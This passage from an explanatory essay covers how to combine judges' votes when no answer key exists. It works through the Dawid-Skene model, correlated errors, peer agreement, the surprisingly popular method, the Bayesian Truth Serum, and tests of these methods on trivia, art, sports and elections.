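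The weights don't have to be very precise. Suppose the person setting them is right only 60 per cent of the time, and estimates each expert's accuracy as the share of cases on which the two agree. The best expert then appears to be right 58 per cent of the time and the worst 52. The weights are far too small, but weighted voting depends only on their relative sizes, and the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time.

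The Dawid-Skene model can also account for bad annotators. If someone labels 90 per cent of comments offensive whatever they contain, the model gives those labels no influence. If someone is always wrong on yes-or-no questions, the model reverses their answers, which are then as informative as those of someone who is always right. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many annotators are like this, the model can't separate "the truth from the lies". Starting the model from a majority vote builds in the assumption that the majority is usually right.

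Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to infer which dictionary sense each of 45 words had in many different sentences, with labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on some of these words, but the model gave one sense a high probability in most sentences. They conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

The model's certainty, though, is the probability that a label is correct if the model's assumptions hold, so it is not direct evidence that the labels were right. The most important assumption is that the annotators' errors are independent once the true category is known.

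### When judges share their errors

Judges can have correlated errors without talking to each other. Suppose 11 judges are each right 80 per cent of the time on two-thirds of the cases (the kind ones) and 20 per cent of the time on the rest (the wicked ones). Each judge is right 60 per cent of the time overall, as in the first example, but the majority is right only 66 per cent of the time instead of 75. The majority gets nearly all the kind cases right and nearly all the wicked ones wrong, so even a thousand judges would do hardly any better.

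Agreement would also make these judges look more accurate than they are. Any two of them agree on 68 per cent of cases, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whether each has an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of being right. The excess agreement of every pair is therefore 0.36, and the three-judge formula gives each judge an accuracy of 80 per cent (or 20) instead of the true 60. The Dawid-Skene algorithm would give the same wrong result, since these judges' answers would look just like those of judges who were 80 per cent accurate on every case.

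For numerical estimates, a formula that Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published in 1985 converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give it as

*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*),

where *J* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If *ρ* is 0.3, then 11 judges carry as much information as 11/(1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75 independent ones. Adding more judges can never raise the total above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

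The formula applies only roughly to votes, but it fits the example with wicked cases quite well. The errors there have a correlation of 0.33, and the majority of 11 is right 66 per cent of the time. A majority of three independent judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be right 65 per cent of the time.

Experts often have the same training, look at the same data and use similar methods, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Language models trained on similar text can share errors for much the same reason. Broomell and Budescu list studies in which experts' judgments had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. High correlations between judgments don't prove that the experts made the same mistakes, since the judgments of perfectly accurate experts would have a correlation of 1.

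Correlated judgments do limit how much a group can improve on its members, whatever the cause. According to a formula that Robin Hogarth published in 1978, the validity of the average of *J* judges' estimates is

typical judge's validity × √(*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)),

where *r* is the average correlation between their judgments. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. They all received the same five pieces of information, such as the number of pages that advertisers had already booked, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If a typical forecaster had a validity of 0.50, averaging three forecasts would raise it to 0.58, and averaging all 13 would raise it only to 0.63.

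### Judges who agree with the others

Most employers want to know which judges to keep, as well as which answers to believe. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) tested the simple method of choosing the judges who agree most often with everyone else.

Suppose two judges are right 90 and 60 per cent of the time, and we compare both with a peer who is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the better judge agrees with the peer on 74 per cent of cases and the worse judge on 56 per cent. In general, the gap is

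difference in agreement = difference in accuracy × (2*p* − 1),

where *p* is the peer's accuracy. The better judge therefore agrees more with any peer who beats chance, and less with any peer who does worse than chance. Nobody may know whether a particular peer beats chance, so Kurvers and colleagues averaged each judge's agreement with all the others. On average, the better of any two judges then scores higher if the rest of the group is right more than half the time.

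They tried this on four sets of yes-or-no judgments for which the correct answers were known.

| Judges | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical questions | 0.84 |
| 99 students | 1,000 questions about which of two US cities is larger | 0.84 |

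These are strong correlations for a method that uses no correct answers. To test whether the method could pick good judges in advance, Kurvers and colleagues ranked judges by their agreement with peers on some cases and measured their accuracy on others. Around 20 to 30 decisions per judge were enough to identify the better ones reliably. Forecasting researchers have used the same idea to give more weight to forecasters whose predictions resemble other people's.

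The weaker result for radiologists may partly reflect how the researchers measured accuracy. They gave equal weight to the share of cancers a radiologist caught and the share of healthy women the radiologist cleared. But only 27 of the 155 mammograms showed cancer, so agreement depended mostly on the healthy women. Being unusually good at spotting cancers would have done little to raise a radiologist's agreement with peers.

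The good judges agreed with one another, while the bad judges agreed with neither the good judges nor each other. This suggests that the bad judges mostly made different mistakes, since they would have agreed with each other if they had all followed the same wrong rule.

The method can fail when a group of annotators follows a shared rule, even if everyone in the group beats chance. Suppose six of ten annotators judge comments by whether they contain swear words, which gives the right label 70 per cent of the time, and the other four read carefully and are right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The six agree perfectly with one another and on 66 per cent of comments with each careful reader, so their average agreement with the other nine annotators is 85 per cent. The careful readers' average is only 71 per cent. An employer who kept the annotators with the highest agreement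 would drop the four most accurate ones. The Dawid-Skene algorithm would rate the six as almost perfectly accurate.

Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when some groups of judges have more closely correlated errors than others, but they saw no sign of this in their data. However, they found that agreement predicted accuracy only on kind cases. On wicked cases, which mislead most people, the judges who agreed most with the others were no better at finding the right answer. The method can therefore be used to pick judges who are good overall, but not to decide whom to consult about a wicked case.

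When nobody knows how accurate the judges are, it can make sense to choose similar ones, because a judge who often disagrees with the others may be wrong more often. In all four datasets, groups of three similar judges made more accurate majority decisions than groups of three dissimilar ones, mainly because their members were more accurate individually. If the judges' validity is held fixed, however, Hogarth's formula implies that a group benefits from members whose judgments differ. With two judges who each have a validity of 0.50, the average has a validity of 0.56 if their judgments have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.65 if the correlation is 0.2. So once an employer has other evidence that two candidates are equally accurate, it makes sense to choose the one who agrees less with the existing judges.

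### When consensus comes from a shared guess

Several researchers have proposed using consensus in place of correct answers, including the psychologist Hillel Einhorn in 1974 and A. H. Ashton in the 1985 article *Does consensus imply accuracy in accounting studies of decision making?* The question matters in accounting because auditors often can't find out whether a judgment was right. Weiss and Shanteau, who developed the CWS index, objected in 2004 that people may agree on poor answers.

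Their objection is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Weiss and colleagues found that consensus beat CWS in their arithmetic and golf experiments, and concluded that consensus can be an effective substitute for correct answers on tasks people do reasonably well. They also described how it could fail even in arithmetic. If everyone simplified a multiplication by rounding the numbers to the nearest ten or hundred, their answers could agree closely and still be wrong.

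The objection is weaker when the correct answer depends on what people think. Agreement within a group is direct evidence of what the group finds offensive, but not of whether a scan shows a tumour. Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory, which resembles the Dawid-Skene model, to estimate both what a culture's members regard as correct and how well each informant knows it.

Davis (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, tested whether agreement among auditors indicates accuracy. The auditors estimated how often various errors occur in the accounts of manufacturing, natural resources and banking companies, a task on which auditors are known to be moderately accurate at best. In manufacturing, those who agreed more with their colleagues were also more accurate, whatever their experience. In natural resources, this was true only of auditors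 with more than 12 months' experience in the industry, and in banking only of those with more than 36 months'.

The less experienced auditors seem to have used the error rates typical of manufacturing as an educated guess about the other two industries. They agreed with one another because they were making the same inaccurate guess. An employer who ranked the newcomers to banking by how much they agreed with one another would probably have favoured those who relied most on what they knew about manufacturing.

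## Why votes and confidence cannot identify the truth, and what predictions about others add

The auditors who were new to banking agreed with one another because they shared a guess. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved that no formula based only on votes and confidence can detect this in general for a single question. That includes formulas that give confident judges more weight or compare the majority's confidence with the minority's. Even if infinitely many perfectly rational judges report their votes and exact confidence, those reports are compatible with any answer being correct.

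Koriat had already found that people can be more confident in a popular mistake than in the truth, which might be due to flaws in human psychology. This proof assumes judges who weigh their evidence perfectly and report it honestly, so its result doesn't depend on such flaws.

### Two questions with identical reports

Suppose a large crowd has to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. For each question, two-thirds of the crowd say yes with 67 per cent confidence, and one-third say no with 83 per cent confidence. The correct answer is yes for Columbia but no for Philadelphia, because the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. A formula that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong.

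Ideal reasoners could give these reports. In the model that Prelec and colleagues use, all the judges start with the same general knowledge, for instance that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Each then receives a private piece of evidence, votes accordingly, and works out how likely that vote is to be right. The judges know how many people would vote yes if the answer were yes and how many would if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct.

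Based on the shared knowledge, the probability that Philadelphia is the capital is 7/12. If it were the capital, 20/21 of the judges would vote yes, and if it weren't, 2/3 still would. For Columbia, the probability is 1/3. If it were the capital, 2/3 of the judges would vote yes, and if it weren't, 1/6 would. These fractions are easier to follow as counts of imaginary judges, divided between the two possibilities in proportion to their probabilities.

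| | Philadelphia: yes votes | Philadelphia: no votes | Columbia: yes votes | Columbia: no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the true answer is yes | 20 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| If the true answer is no | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Twenty of the 30 yes votes on Philadelphia occur where yes is true, so a yes voter should be 67 per cent confident. Five of the six no votes occur where no is true, so a no voter should be 83 per cent confident. The Columbia counts give the same percentages, from 4 out of 6 yes votes and 10 out of 12 no votes.

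The votes also match, with a two-to-one majority for yes on both questions. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the crowd votes as in the bottom row, with 10 yes votes to 5 no votes. Columbia is the capital, so the crowd votes as in the top row, with 4 yes votes to 2 no votes.

The same confidence can come from different mixtures of shared and private evidence. A yes voter on Philadelphia starts at 58 per cent from shared knowledge, and private evidence raises this only to 67. A yes voter on Columbia starts at 33 per cent and also reaches 67, so the private evidence must be much stronger. Weighting votes by confidence counts the shared knowledge again for every voter. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the missing quantity is "how confident they are that they have unique information".

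### The proof

Almost any set of votes and confidence ratings could come from a pair of questions like these. For a yes-or-no question, the proof is a recipe for filling in the table:

1. Choose either answer and suppose that it is true. Enter the votes that the crowd actually cast in that answer's row.
2. Use the judges' confidence to fill in the other row. If yes voters are 67 per cent confident, the "no" row needs one yes vote for every two in the "yes" row. If no voters are 83 per cent confident, the "no" row needs five no votes for every one in the "yes" row.
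3. The finished table describes ideal judges who would report exactly these votes and this confidence if the chosen answer were true.

If we choose "yes" and enter 4 and 2 in the top row, the bottom row must be 2 and 10, and we get the Columbia table. If we choose "no" and enter 10 and 5 in the bottom row, the top row must be 20 and 1, and we get the Philadelphia table. The reports fit both tables equally well.

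The recipe also works for any number of answers and any number of kinds of evidence. If a share *f* of the judges have a certain kind of evidence and give the chosen answer a probability *c*, the entry in the chosen answer's row is *f*. The entry in the row for any other answer, to which the same judges give a probability *d*, is *f* × *d*/*c*. The entries in each column are then proportional to the judges' probabilities, and the chosen answer's row contains exactly what the crowd reported.

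The recipe fails only if some judge gives the chosen answer a probability of zero, because dividing by *c* is then impossible. Ideal judges rule out an answer only when it is false, so a single zero from one of them would show that the answer is false, but real people are often certain and wrong.

Votes are still useful evidence despite the theorem. When Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal judges answering many randomly generated yes-or-no questions, single judges were right 75 per cent of the time and majorities 86 per cent. Majorities of 90 per cent were right about nine times in ten, while majorities of 55 per cent did little better than chance. An employer who follows the majority will usually be right under these conditions, but can't tell from votes and confidence which majorities are wrong.

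### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The two tables differ in the row for the case that isn't true. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 95 per cent of the crowd would have voted yes, so 67 per cent is a poor result for "yes". If Columbia had not been the capital, only 17 per cent would have voted yes, so 67 per cent is a good result. The 95 and 17 per cent figures can't be worked out from votes and confidence, but the judges know them.

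Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each judge to vote and to predict how many people will vote each way. They then choose the surprisingly popular answer, the one with more votes than the judges predicted on average.

An ideal judge who doesn't know which answer is true predicts a weighted average of the two possible results. A yes voter on Philadelphia assigns probability 2/3 to the world where 95 per cent vote yes and 1/3 to the world where 67 per cent do, and so expects 86 per cent. The other predictions are calculated the same way.

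| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes share that yes voters expect | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share that no voters expect | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Actual yes share | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The proof that this works for any two answers has two steps. First, an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Judges vote yes if they find "yes" probable enough, and no otherwise, so yes voters on average give "yes" a higher probability than no voters do. For ideal judges, a yes vote is therefore evidence for "yes", and by Bayes' rule yes votes must be more common when "yes" is true.

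For the second step, let *T* be the share who would vote yes if "yes" were true, and *F* the smaller share who would vote yes if it were false. A judge who gives "yes" a probability *q* predicts *qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*, which lies between the two. If "yes" is true, the actual share is *T*, and the judge's prediction falls short by

*T* − [*qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*] = (1 − *q*)(*T* − *F*).

This is never negative, and it is positive for every judge who has any doubt. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too low whenever "yes" is true. By the same argument, the average prediction for "no" is too low whenever "no" is true. The proof doesn't require a majority, or even any particular judge, to be right.

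The surprise equals the judges' average doubt about the truth multiplied by *T* − *F*, which comes to 14 percentage points for Philadelphia and 25 for Columbia. If the truth has little effect on how people vote, the surprise is small, and a few unusual votes or careless predictions could hide it.

In these examples, the predictions in effect replace the usual 50 per cent threshold with a different one for each question. "Yes" is surprisingly popular if it gets more than 83 per cent of the vote on Philadelphia, or more than 33 per cent on Columbia. These thresholds are the shares of yes votes in each table as a whole (30 out of 36, and 6 out of 18), which are the shares one would expect before seeing any votes. With ten ideal judges, luck would push the Philadelphia vote over its threshold about 10 per cent of the time, and with 30, about 1 per cent of the time.

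### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, more than one can be surprisingly popular. Suppose a crowd has to choose the capital of Australia from Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. The three cities start out equally likely to be the capital, and the judges know how people would vote if each city were the capital.

| Answer | Votes if Sydney were the capital | Votes if Melbourne were | Votes if Canberra is (actual) | Average prediction | Normalised score |
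|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 80% | 60% | 45% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Melbourne | 15% | 35% | 30% | 27% | 1.13 |
| Canberra | 5% | 5% | 25% | 13% | 2.14 |

Melbourne and Canberra both beat their predictions. To choose between them, Prelec and colleagues calculate a "prediction-normalized vote" for each answer *k*:

*V*(*k*) = *v*(*k*) × Σ *p*(*i* | *k*)/*p*(*k* | *i*), added up over every answer *i*.

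Here *v*(*k*) is the share of votes that *k* received, *p*(*i* | *k*) is the share that *k*'s voters predict for *i*, and *p*(*k* | *i*) is the share that *i*'s voters predict for *k*. In the example, Canberra's voters expect 52.1 per cent of people to say Sydney, and Sydney's voters expect 9.9 per cent to say Canberra, so the term for Sydney is 5.29. The term for Melbourne is 28.6/12.5, or 2.29, and the term for Canberra is 1. Canberra's score is 0.25 × (5.29 + 2.29 + 1) = 2.14, the highest of the three.

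By Bayes' rule, each ratio in the sum measures how common votes for *i* are relative to votes for *k*, averaged over all possible worlds. Summing the ratios and multiplying by *v*(*k*) therefore gives the actual share of votes for *k* divided by the share expected in advance. For Canberra, the expected share was 11.7 per cent and the actual share was 25 per cent. Applying Bayes' rule again shows that the score is proportional to the probability that *k*'s voters assign to the true answer, whichever that is.

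The formula therefore finds the voters who give the true answer the highest probability, and picks the answer they voted for. Prelec and colleagues give an example where this answer is wrong. Voters for the first answer give it a probability of 40 per cent, while voters for the second give the first 45 per cent and the second 55. If the first answer is true, the second group gives it a higher probability than the first group does, so the formula wrongly picks the second answer. To rule this out, the theorem requires each answer's own voters to give it a higher probability than any other voters do.

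Predicting how votes will divide among many answers is also hard. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that judges ranking several items would need to predict how often each possible ranking will occur. There are 24 rankings of four items and more than 3.6 million of ten, so the researchers ask judges for less, such as which item they think most people will put first.

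Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, use a different pair of questions. Judges state how probable they find each answer and what they expect the crowd's average probability to be. On Philadelphia, yes voters give "yes" a probability of 66.7 per cent and expect an average of 59.5, while no voters give it 16.7 and expect 52.4. If *A* is the crowd's average when "yes" is true and *B* is the average when it is false, then

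0.667*A* + 0.333*B* = 59.5 and 0.167*A* + 0.833*B* = 52.4.

The solution is *A* = 64 and *B* = 50. The crowd's actual average is 50 per cent, so the answer must be no. A question with more possible answers requires more equations, so the method needs at least as many judges with suitably different beliefs as there are answers.

### What the judges have to know

The surprisingly popular method needs no answer key, but it relies on the judges to know how an answer key would have affected the votes. This is demanding, though often easier than it sounds. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also know that many others will say Philadelphia. People who say Philadelphia only have to expect most people to agree with them, which they can do without knowing about Harrisburg.

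The method can tolerate some errors in these predictions. Prelec and colleagues show that it still works if judges consider only the world they find more likely. In the Philadelphia example, yes voters would then predict a yes vote of 95 per cent and no voters 67 per cent, and their average of 86 per cent would still be above the actual share. Other judges may find the task too hard and predict an even split, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. The method would wrongly choose "yes" for Philadelphia once about 46 per cent of the judges, drawn equally from both sides, predicted an even split.

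Experts who overestimate how much others know are a bigger problem for the method. If the no voters on Philadelphia assumed their knowledge was common and expected only 20 per cent of people to say yes, the average prediction for "yes" would fall to 64 per cent. "Yes" would then be surprisingly popular even though it is wrong. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, warns that this "curse of knowledge" could defeat the method, and suggests reminding judges to consider whether they are in a minority. He also speculates that asking for predictions before confidence might help people distinguish between the two.

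The method fails if nobody has the decisive information. Suppose the Philadelphia question goes to a class that has never heard of Harrisburg. Then 95 per cent of the pupils vote yes, as people would if Philadelphia were the capital. If they make the same predictions as before, because they believe some classmates would know better if Philadelphia weren't the capital, the average prediction is 85 per cent. "Yes" is then both popular and surprisingly popular, but wrong. If the pupils realise that nobody in the class knows anything useful, they should expect the same vote whichever answer is true, so *T* − *F* is zero and there is no difference for the method to detect.

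The same would happen with a panel made up only of auditors who were new to banking. Adding one auditor with long experience might not help much, because one vote can be too few to make an answer noticeably more popular than the panel predicted. Prelec and colleagues accept that their method can find only the best answer the available evidence supports, and they suggest wording questions to reflect this, such as by asking a forecaster whether, "given current evidence", a rise in temperature is more likely than not.

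False information can also look like expert knowledge. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. In a survey of everyone on Earth, the members would say yes and hardly anyone else would predict those votes, so the end of the world would be the surprisingly popular answer. Like someone who knows about Harrisburg, the members have information that others lack, but theirs is wrong. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all the judges know how often each kind of evidence would turn up in each possible world.

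The judges' evidence must also be reasonably independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues allow some correlation, but warn that their assumption doesn't suit political questions where everyone relies on the same few unreliable news sources.

### Paying for honest answers

Judges also have to report honestly. Someone who wants a particular answer to win could predict that very few others will choose it, so that its actual share of the vote looks surprisingly high. Without an answer key, a manager can't pay judges directly for accuracy, so their pay has to depend on other people's reports.

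In 2004 Prelec proposed a payment scheme for this purpose, the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks for the same two reports as the surprisingly popular method and pays for both. Paying for accurate predictions is straightforward, because the manager can count the votes. The pay for an answer is

log(actual share of votes / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one. Answers that turn out more common than predicted earn money, and answers that turn out less common lose it.

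In the Philadelphia example, each judge maximizes their expected score by being honest, provided the others are honest too, even though the scoring may seem to reward unusual opinions. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Report | Score if Philadelphia were the capital | Score when it isn't (actual) | Average score a yes believer expects | Average score a no believer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
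| Yes | +0.11 | −0.19 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| No | −1.13 | +0.62 | −0.55 | +0.32 |

A judge who believes "yes" thinks there is a two-thirds chance of being in the world where "no" scores −1.13, so the judge should expect a lower score from lying than from reporting "yes". A judge who believes "no" thinks that world is unlikely, so that judge should report "no".

The scheme is most obviously useful when only the judge knows the answer. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it to encourage psychologists to admit to questionable research practices. Honest answers to such questions are usually accurate, because people generally know what they have done. But a radiologist who honestly reports seeing no tumour may still have missed one.

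Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed another scheme, peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The manager, not the judge, predicts what a randomly chosen peer will report. To do this, the manager must already know how one judge's honest report changes the chances of another's. On Philadelphia, if a judge reported yes, the manager would forecast an 86 per cent chance that the peer says yes. If the judge reported no, the forecast would be 71 per cent. The manager pays the judge according to the accuracy of the forecast.

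If the pay is 1 minus the squared error, a judge who believes yes expects to earn 0.88 by reporting honestly and 0.86 by lying. But if all the judges agree to say yes whatever they believe, each earns 0.98. Nobody would gain by breaking the agreement, since a judge who reported no would earn only 0.92. Hosseini and colleagues note that researchers have since developed peer-prediction schemes with better guarantees against such outcomes.

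Even without collusion, both schemes pay people to report what they believe, and two-thirds of the ideal judges believe that Philadelphia is the capital. Paying them more wouldn't change this unless it led them to look for new evidence. In the class that has never heard of Harrisburg, nearly every answer could be wrong even if every pupil is honest. Payments might also encourage judges to look at the wrong evidence. If most annotators base their labels on swear words, a newcomer who wants to predict those labels has a reason to check for swear words too.

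The Bayesian Truth Serum can still help find the truth, because it gives the higher score to the minority who are right about Philadelphia. But this depends on some judges having better information and the others knowing how such information would affect the votes. A judge can have good reason to be honest even when nobody on the panel has any idea of the answer.

### Repeated answers from the same judges

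The theorem covers repeated answers as well as single votes, because its "kinds of evidence" can be anything that distinguishes one judge from another, including a judge's whole record of answers to a question. For example, a very large crowd could answer a yes-or-no question twice, and the judges could then state how probable they find "yes".

| Answers on the two passes | Actual share of judges | Probability they give "yes" | Share if the answer were no, supposing "yes" is true | Share if the answer were yes, supposing "no" is true |
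|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 60% | 75% | 17% | 88% |
| Changed | 20% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| No both times | 20% | 20% | 67% | 2% |

All three of the usual signals favour "yes": most judges repeat their answers, most of the repeated answers are "yes", and the judges who repeat "yes" are fairly confident in it. Yet the recipe can make these reports fit either answer. Ideal judges could give them when "yes" is true, if only 17 per cent would have said "yes" twice had the answer been "no". They could also give them when "no" is true, if 88 per cent would have said "yes" twice had the answer been "yes".

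More passes would add rows to the table, but the ambiguity would remain unless some judge became certain. The earlier retest calculations showed that we can't tell from one judge's consistency whether the judge is accurate or repeating an error. The theorem extends this result to infinitely many judges who also report their confidence perfectly.

Predictions about other people can settle the question here too. These judges would on average expect 42 per cent of the crowd to say yes both times if "yes" is true, and 76 per cent if "no" is true. The actual share, 60 per cent, is higher than they would expect in the first case and lower than in the second, so the employer can tell which answer is true by asking the judges for their predictions.

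Asking the judges to predict their own second answers would not replace asking them to predict other people's answers. Someone who has always believed that Philadelphia is the capital can correctly predict that they will say so again next month, but that prediction does not indicate how many people would give that answer if it were false.

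## How the surprisingly popular method has performed

The proof that the surprisingly popular answer is correct assumes an infinite crowd of ideal judges. Real panels are small, and their members can only guess how others will vote. The method still performed very well in its inventors' tests. Later tests by other researchers, on football games, elections, rankings and language models, have had less consistent success.

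### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

McCoy describes the inventors' tests of the method, which covered 490 yes-or-no items. Three groups at MIT and Princeton judged the same 50 statements about US state capitals. Online workers answered 80 trivia questions, and dermatologists decided whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. A group of art professionals and a group of MIT students each judged whether 90 twentieth-century artworks were worth more than $30,000. Everyone also predicted how the rest of their group would answer.

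Across all 490 items, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3 per cent fewer errors than following the majority. On the 210 items for which judges had also rated their confidence, the method led to 30.8 per cent fewer errors than following the majority and 21.1 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also led to 22.2 per cent fewer than choosing the answer with the more confident supporters, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.07).

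The improvement was largest for state capitals, where errors fell by 48 per cent. Because three groups had judged the same statements, McCoy could check whether the same mistakes recurred. The majority was wrong about several states in all three groups, so its errors were largely bias. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong about a few states each time, but the states differed between groups, so its errors were closer to noise.

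These statements suited the method well because 33 of the 50, like the one about Philadelphia, named a well-known city that is not the state's capital. Some of the improvement may also have come from making "yes" harder to reach in general, which helps when most correct answers are "no".

The art test shows how a majority vote can do worse than the individual judges. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A professional who doesn't recognise a work can sensibly fall back on the knowledge that few works sell for such high prices. But all the professionals know this, so a vote counts the same knowledge once for every judge.

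The professionals also knew that their colleagues would rarely choose a high price. Their predictions lowered the share of votes needed for the method to choose a high price from 50 per cent to about 25, which removed the bias towards low prices. The method then told expensive works from cheap ones as well as the best individual professionals did. It also matched the best individual students, although only 5 of the 20 students could reliably tell the difference on their own, compared with 14 of the 20 professionals.

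### How far the predictions moved the threshold

On trivia, the method reduced errors by only 14 per cent, probably because the online workers mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, which pulls the result towards the majority's answer. Their average prediction was between 40 and 60 per cent on 81 per cent of the trivia items, compared with 22 per cent of the items in the other studies.

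The size of this effect can be estimated from the average predictions that McCoy reports. Suppose a share *v* of the judges say yes. If yes voters expect a yes share of *Y* and no voters expect *N*, the average prediction is *vY* + (1 − *v*)*N*. "Yes" is surprisingly popular when *v* is larger than this, which happens when

*v* > *N* / (1 − *Y* + *N*).

| Judges and task | Meaning of "yes" | Yes share that yes voters expect | Yes share that no voters expect | Yes votes needed |
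|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, state capitals | The statement is true | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Online workers, trivia | The statement is true | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Dermatologists, skin lesions | Malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Students, art | Over $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Professionals, art | Over $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

These are averages, so the threshold for any one question could be higher or lower. But with a typical threshold of 52 per cent, the method has few chances to overrule a majority. It isn't clear whether the questions or the people were responsible, because only the trivia study used online workers.

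The method did not need very good predictions to work. Depending on the study, between half and three-quarters of the judges gave too little weight to their own answers when they predicted the group's. McCoy points out that the proof only requires judges to predict a vote somewhere between the two possible results, which these judges still do.

Small studies can easily miss a real advantage. When McCoy simulated 1,000 studies in which 30 ideal judges answered 50 questions, the method was significantly better than the majority in only 392 of them, partly because the majority was already right so often. A single study that finds no improvement, or only a small one, is therefore weak evidence either way.

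### Predicting games and elections

Nobody can know who will win a future American football game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. The first test of the method on future events used the National Football League's 256 regular-season games in 2017. Online participants picked the winners and estimated how many others would agree with them. The researchers applied the method to the participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", a group they chose after exploring the data.

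Lee, Danileiko and Vi first reported that the method had picked 174 winners, slightly more than a simple majority of the same participants. But a coding error had matched some picks with the wrong predictions and confidence ratings. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”* gives the corrected score as 170, slightly below the majority's. The method still did better than 69 of the 94 media experts in the study, but a simple majority vote would have too, and it doesn't require the extra predictions.

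In one game, the method wrongly picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers. Most participants expected the Steelers to win, and on average they predicted that 20 per cent of the group would pick the Browns. The method chose the Browns because 22 per cent did. The group averaged about 18 members a week, so the difference of two percentage points amounted to less than one vote.

The method was also right about two other games that Lee and colleagues describe, but those surprises were small too, at 4 and 8 percentage points. When *n* independent judges vote, chance typically shifts a yes share of *v* by about √(*v*(1 − *v*)/*n*), which is 12 points for 18 evenly divided judges. All three surprises could therefore easily have been luck, even where the method chose correctly.

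In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three preregistered studies. Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and basketball fans, recruited mostly from online forums, predicted 465 games. In the football and election studies, the researchers also analysed the participants who scored highest on a knowledge quiz. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

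| Group | Majority | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Football, tested experts | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| Elections, tested experts | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Basketball fans | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

Among all the football students, the surprisingly popular method did worst of the three methods. Individually, these students were right only 52.8 per cent of the time, so they had little knowledge for any method to extract. A statistical model from the website FiveThirtyEight, which used no votes, was right about 62 per cent of the games.

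The method did best among the tested experts and the basketball fans, who knew far more about their sport than typical students or online workers. But the differences are small, adding up to 12.5 more correct predictions than the majority's out of 791, with a tie counted as half. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and describe the basketball study as somewhat exploratory because they departed from their registered plan.

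The method's poor election results with self-declared experts are more likely due to their small number than to overconfidence. There were only 32 of them, and each participant predicted 25 of the 110 races, so they supplied about seven predictions per race, compared with about 26 from the tested experts. With seven evenly divided judges, chance typically moves the vote by 19 percentage points. Individually, the self-declared experts were right 68.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the tested experts (67.0 per cent).

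### Rankings and hidden experts

Hosseini and colleagues tested their version of the method for rankings on 720 online workers. The workers compared four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price, with 20 questions of each kind. Some gave only their top choice and others ranked all four. Some also predicted the group's most common top choice, or its most common ranking.

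The researchers broke each ranking into its six pairs, such as whether Russia has more people than Vietnam, and looked for the surprisingly popular answer to each pair. The workers' predictions did not include percentages, so the researchers had to assign them. For instance, a worker who ranked Russia above Vietnam and expected most others to do the same might count as predicting that 65 per cent would. The researchers chose the percentages that worked best on 15 questions with known answers, so the method still relied partly on an answer key.

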